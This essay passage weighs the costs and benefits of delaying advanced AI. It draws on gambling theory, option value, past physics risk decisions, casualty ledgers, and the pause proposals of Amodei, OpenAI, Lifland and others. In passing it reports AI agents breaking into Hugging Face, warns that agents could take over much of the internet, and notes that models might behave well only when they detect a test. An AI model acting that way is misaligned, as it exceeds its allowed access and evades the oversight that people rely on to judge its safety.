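Some opponents of rapid AI development use an argument about repeated bets. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money every round, with a 75% chance of doubling it and a 25% chance of losing it. Her average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 50% a round, but after ten rounds she has a 94% chance of having nothing. The high average comes from the few cases in which she never loses.

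Under the Kelly criterion, a 1950s formula for how much to bet, she stakes half her money each time. In the long run her wealth then typically grows by about 14% a round, and she is never wiped out.

Most new technologies put only some people at risk. If an aircraft crashes or a medicine harms its first patients, others survive, learn from the failure and try again. Nobody could do that after a technology killed everyone. If humanity takes ten such risks, each with a 5% chance of extinction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. After 50, the chance is under 8%.

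The argument against taking such gambles repeatedly is strong, but it does not show that humanity should never take one. The Kelly criterion is best for someone who values money logarithmically or wants the fastest long-run growth, whereas a gambler who cared only about average wealth would rationally stake everything. A single gamble could also be worthwhile if it removed the need for later ones, as people hope an aligned superintelligence would.

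*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that hope. Nielsen expects even a perfectly obedient superintelligence to speed up the discovery of the simple recipes for catastrophe mentioned earlier, which he calls "recipes for ruin". Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what people have already built. A missile, for example, is much less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. But some recipes might defeat every defence. Successfully launching a superintelligence could then lead to more gambles, at a faster rate.

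Waiting also carries risk, but the gambling argument, like the comparison with Russian roulette, assumes that declining to play is safe. If the background risk were 20% per century, the invented figure used earlier, humanity would have only an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years without AI. The argument therefore supports refusal only if the background risk is small or likely to fall.

Like gamblers, AI developers can also make smaller bets. They can release a limited system, study its failures and expand access gradually. The break-ins of July 2026 were losses that people could learn from. Nielsen wants safety and capability to accelerate together, which he calls "coceleration". He includes safety measures that markets are unlikely to supply, since a company gains little from protecting people against other companies' systems. But small bets help only while failures stay small. Eventually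 a system may be so powerful that humanity could not recover from its first serious failure, and rivals may risk everyone's lives by releasing such a system before more careful developers have finished testing.

### Keeping the choice open

Extinction is permanent, while a decision to wait can usually be reversed. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives "option value". Suppose the risk from AI is either 2% or 40%, and both seem equally likely. A successful future with AI is worth 100, a future without it is worth 80, and extinction is worth zero. A test would reveal the true risk, but the delay would sacrifice 1 unit of value.

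| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 79 |
| Never build | 80 |
| Wait for a perfect test, then decide | 88 |
| Wait for a test that is right 75% of the time | 83.3 |
| Wait for a test that reveals nothing | 79 |

Someone choosing only between building advanced AI now and never building it would narrowly reject building it. Waiting for a test of the risk is much better than either, because people would build if the test showed a 2% risk and refuse if it showed 40%. Waiting helps even if the test does not make AI any safer, as long as the result is informative. Much of this benefit disappears if models learn to behave well only when they detect a test.

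Information is also useless if it cannot change the decision. If a future without AI is worth only 20, for example, building is the better choice even at a 40% risk, because it is still worth 60. The test then has no value. This helps explain why people who see a world without advanced AI as a disaster are less interested in waiting for evidence. They could still favour a delay that made AI safer.

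Some delays become permanent. A treaty might create an agency with an incentive to preserve itself, or a war might destroy the industry needed to build AI. If a delay has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the value of waiting for the perfect test falls only from 88 to about 87 when a future without AI is worth 80. When that future is worth 20, waiting for the test is worth 72, less than the 79 from building immediately. People who die during even a short delay also cannot benefit from a later launch.

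Weitzman saw the same difficulty in climate policy. Emitting greenhouse gases may turn out to be a hugely expensive, irreversible mistake, but so may investing heavily in unneeded clean energy. Policymakers can correct course as they learn more, but the climate responds so slowly that the correction may come too late. Still, waiting has produced useful knowledge. In 2009 Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, while the IPCC now puts the threshold for that probability at 5°C.

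A pause is easier to defend if it has an end date, a list of questions for researchers to answer, and a procedure for resuming. Developers can keep some options open themselves by storing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on secure computers, because nobody can recall every copy once they publish the weights.

### What risk did physicists accept?

Scientists have twice had to decide, with little public involvement, whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself.

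Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Bethe maintained that the calculations had shown the disaster was impossible, so the figure may reflect Compton's memory more than how the project reached its decision.

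The benefit he had in mind was beating Nazi Germany to the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the people who had accepted the risk for that reason still went ahead with the first test in July.

Physicists also made mistakes about nuclear reactions. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The chance of such an error can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the stated figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about particle colliders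 in 2010.

The colliders raised fears of tiny black holes, or of "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, one group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the chance of a strangelet disaster below one in 50 million. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that this limit still allowed an expected 120 deaths. He calculated that the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵ to match the standards governments apply to radiation. Most of the reviewers thought theoretical arguments ruled out the danger anyway.

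The 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider relied heavily on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions, without destroying them. The reviewers were physicists, several of them from CERN, which runs the collider. They had the necessary expertise but also a stake in the experiment.

| Decision | Risk figure | Who judged it | Benefit sought |
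|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | Limit of 3 in a million, as Compton recalled it | Scientists on a secret military project | Getting the bomb before Germany |
| New York collider | Below 1 in 50 million | Physicists | Knowledge about matter |
| Advanced AI | Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 | Mainly the companies building it, with some government oversight | Cures, wealth, military power and protection from other dangers |

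Ord's figure for AI is about 33,000 times Compton's limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is over 1,200 times that limit. Compton's limit is not necessarily right for AI, because AI might prevent deaths and other catastrophes, while leaving a collider switched off exposes nobody to a comparable danger. But even if AI ended all the risk from nuclear war and climate change for a century, the break-even risk of 0.2% would be nearly 700 times Compton's limit. The physicists could also test their fears against known laws and natural experiments, such as the survival of other worlds struck by cosmic rays, before they went ahead. AI developers have no natural experiment showing that other worlds have survived superintelligence.

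## What would delaying advanced AI by one or two years cost and gain?

In July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In the letter's opening, they warned that companies may be close to automating AI research. Their request mentions neither nuclear war nor climate change.

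In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Because researchers can learn this from today's models, he argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

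Amodei's main reasons for building AI are cures for disease, economic growth, stronger democracy and the fear that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. He lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as dangers, but does not include nuclear war or climate change among either the reasons or the dangers.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This argument also makes no reference to nuclear war or climate change, and it assumes that the winner will control what it builds, which Amodei doubts.

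### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, but Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

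Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, call nuclear war and bioterrorism "real threats" in their website's answer to *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* They consider superintelligence more pressing because companies are spending a significant share of the world's economy on making AI more capable, while nobody is racing to sell larger nuclear weapons. They compare AI to a reactor that grows more profitable as its fuel is enriched, until at some unknown level of enrichment it ignites the atmosphere. They don't mention climate change in this answer.

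It also claims that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. This implies that the chance of disaster is at least close to 50%, which is high enough that anyone who accepts the estimate has little need to compare AI with nuclear war.

### A ledger for the delay

None of these positions includes a calculation of what a delay would cost. A simple one needs six assumptions:

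- The delay postpones the launch of superintelligence by exactly one or two years and changes nothing else.
- A successful launch ends all existential risk from nuclear war and climate change, which together come to 0.002% a year on Ord's figures.
- Success also halves deaths from all causes immediately.
- A failed launch kills everyone immediately.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the person's age.
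- The world has 8.2 billion people, of whom 170,000 die each day.

A two-year delay then adds about 0.004 percentage points of existential risk. If the extra safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than that, the delay makes humanity more likely to survive.

The delay also costs lives. Halving the number of daily deaths would save 85,000 people a day, or about 62 million over two years, which is 0.76% of humanity. Someone who wants to minimise deaths among people now alive would therefore want the delay to cut the AI risk by about 0.8 points. (With an AI risk of 10%, the exact figure is nearer 0.7, because if the launch was going to fail anyway, the delay gives everyone two more years of life.)

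The table shows how much a delay would have to lower the AI risk under these and other assumptions.

| What the calculation counts | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with nuclear war and climate change as the other hazards | 0.002 points | 0.004 points |
| The same, with engineered pandemics added | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if each person who dies during the delay loses 10 years and extinction costs 40 years each | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
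| Lives, if success halves deaths | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Lives, if success prevents almost all deaths | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

On the person-affecting view, ordinary deaths count about 190 times as much as the existential risk from nuclear war and climate change. Nuclear wars that leave survivors add little to the total, as in the lifespan models.

On the impersonal view, the 62 million deaths and the 0.004 percentage points of risk balance if about 1.6 trillion people would live in the future. That is about 190 times the number alive now, or about 12,000 years of births at the present rate. If humanity would last longer than that, the 0.004 points outweigh the deaths.

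The assumption about medicine is the most doubtful, since even a superintelligence would probably take years to halve the death rate. But slower progress would not greatly reduce the deaths caused by the delay, because every later improvement would still arrive two years late. The delay would cause fewer deaths if existing AI or ordinary research could deliver some of the same treatments. If they could deliver a quarter of the benefit during the delay, the 62 million deaths would fall to about 47 million.

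### Would two years make enough difference?

The next table shows how much two years of safety work would lower the AI risk at several rates of safety progress. The highest rate is Gan's. The starting risks are the superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates for extinction by 2100 and Ord's estimate for the century. Using these estimates as the risk of launching advanced AI today is a simplification, because all three already include the effect of future safety work and the chance that nobody builds advanced AI.

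| AI risk today | 2% a year | 10% a year | 64% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.015 points | 0.07 points | 0.33 points |
| 3% (AI experts) | 0.12 points | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% (Ord) | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 8.7 points |

Every figure in the table is above 0.004, so a two-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival in all nine cases if the only other hazards are nuclear war and climate change. Only three exceed 0.8 points, the reduction in AI risk needed to offset 62 million deaths. On the superforecasters' estimate, no amount of safety work could achieve that reduction, because the total AI risk is only half that large. At Ord's estimate of 10%, safety progress of about 4% a year would be enough.

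Pessimists about AI have even less reason to object to a delay. If the risk today is 50%, half of the people who seem to die because of the delay would die anyway, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay falls to about 0.4 percentage points. Safety progress of 1% a year would reduce the risk by more than twice that.

Whether researchers would use the time well is harder to predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a fair criticism of any comparison of costs and gains that starts from a single risk figure. A two-year delay could lower the risk a great deal if researchers spent it on testing and redesign, but it might not lower the risk at all if they spent it waiting for permission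 to resume.

By the time he published that essay, Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These are good uses of the time, but better security doesn't show that anyone can control a system much more capable than people.

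In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, doubts that one or two years would be enough. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Both are objecting to ending the delay after two years. Cutting the risk from 10% to 8% would easily outweigh the harm of a two-year delay, but most people would still find the remaining risk intolerable.

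### How much delay would the proposals buy?

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors, along with independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Lifland estimates that such a waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If superintelligence were delayed as long, 9 to 13 million more people would die under the ledger's assumptions, and the delay would have to cut AI risk by 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points to offset those deaths.

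Postponing one training run delays advanced AI much less, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland's model suggests that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, but they illustrate how a pause can be more than ten times as long as the delay it causes. Treating Anthropic's six-week pause as a six-week delay would greatly exaggerate both its cost and its benefit.

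OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first test would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This limit has no end date, so the delay could last a month or for ever. The number of lives lost to the delay would depend on how quickly monitoring improves.

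### What if rivals continue?

This comparison of costs and gains assumes that a delay postpones superintelligence everywhere. If only one developer waits, the delay may just change who gets there first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may prefer a general slowdown but still have reason to race when it can't trust the others to slow down. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

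Suppose a careful developer could lower its risk from 10% to 8.1% by waiting two years, but a rival might launch first with a risk of 20%. Waiting would then increase the overall risk if the rival had more than about a 16% chance of launching first. Someone who also counts the 62 million deaths would wait only if that chance were below about 10%.

Amodei would try to keep China behind by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting American models from theft. *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Controls that protect the American lead make it safer for the United States to slow down but give China less reason to join in.

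Lifland thinks the American lead is much too short for the slowdown he wants. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. His plan therefore depends on telling, within a few months, whether China is complying or secretly continuing.

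**Stockpiled computing power** could also cancel the benefit of a delay. If developers kept buying chips during a two-year halt and their computing power doubled each year, they would have four times as much by the end. They might then make an advance in one step that would otherwise have taken several, with fewer chances to discover problems in intermediate systems. In the example above, the benefit of waiting would disappear if this jump raised the launch risk from 8.1% back to 10%, a relative increase of 23%.

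This danger is greatest if a halt stops training but not chip purchases, and then ends suddenly. Developers could avoid much of it by increasing the size of their models gradually after the halt. Amodei's plan would lessen it somewhat, because training would continue at a slower pace. A limit on the total computing power used for AI research would reduce the danger more directly, but governments would need to know where the chips were.

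### Enforcing a pause between nuclear powers

Under the Sanders bill, some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. That could deter an American executive but not a foreign government, so the bill also calls for international agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban that covers research into better algorithms as well as computing infrastructure. Inspectors can count large data centres much more easily than they can detect a small group of researchers with a new idea.

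If a nuclear-armed state broke the agreement, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or attack them. Sabotage or an attack could start a war. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war would have about a 1 in 50 chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects. Raising the chance of such a war by one percentage point would add 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, five times the 0.004 points that the delay itself adds.

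The effect on people now alive is larger. In the worst famine estimate, about 79% of humanity would be without food two years after a war between the United States and Russia. If all of those people died, an extra 1% chance of such a war would cause about 65 million expected deaths, slightly more than the delay itself would cause.

The two views can then disagree about enforcement. Suppose a pause would cut the AI risk by 1.9 points. On the person-affecting view, the pause stops being worthwhile once enforcing it raises the chance of all-out war by about 1.4 points. On the impersonal view, the limit is 95 points. Few people would accept that, and they would have good reason to doubt the assumption that only one in 50 such wars would prevent recovery. If one in five did, the limit would be 9.5 points.

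A pause could also make war less likely, because rivals would no longer fear that one country was about to gain a decisive advantage. Compared with an unrestrained race, a treaty that both sides want and can check probably lowers the risk of war, but bombing a country that never agreed to stop almost certainly raises it.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Adding up gains and losses doesn't show whether anyone accepted them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper on timing for leaving out consent altogether. He thinks people who want to build superintelligence should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might consider too strict.

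He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would dismiss the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, but it is a reasonable challenge to anyone who would impose such a gamble because they think people ought to want it.

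People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. Most of the 62 million would be old or ill, and younger, healthier voters could outvote them. But a failed launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a delay withholds a rescue that may never come. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one would therefore accept a delay even if it cut the risk by less than 0.8 points.

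Amodei wants some of the extra time used for public deliberation. Two years might be enough for national debates and new laws, but Haggstrom doesn't explain how anyone would get most of the world to agree. Whether the US Congress voted to ban superintelligence or to let companies build it, about 96% of the people whose lives depend on the result would have no vote in American elections.
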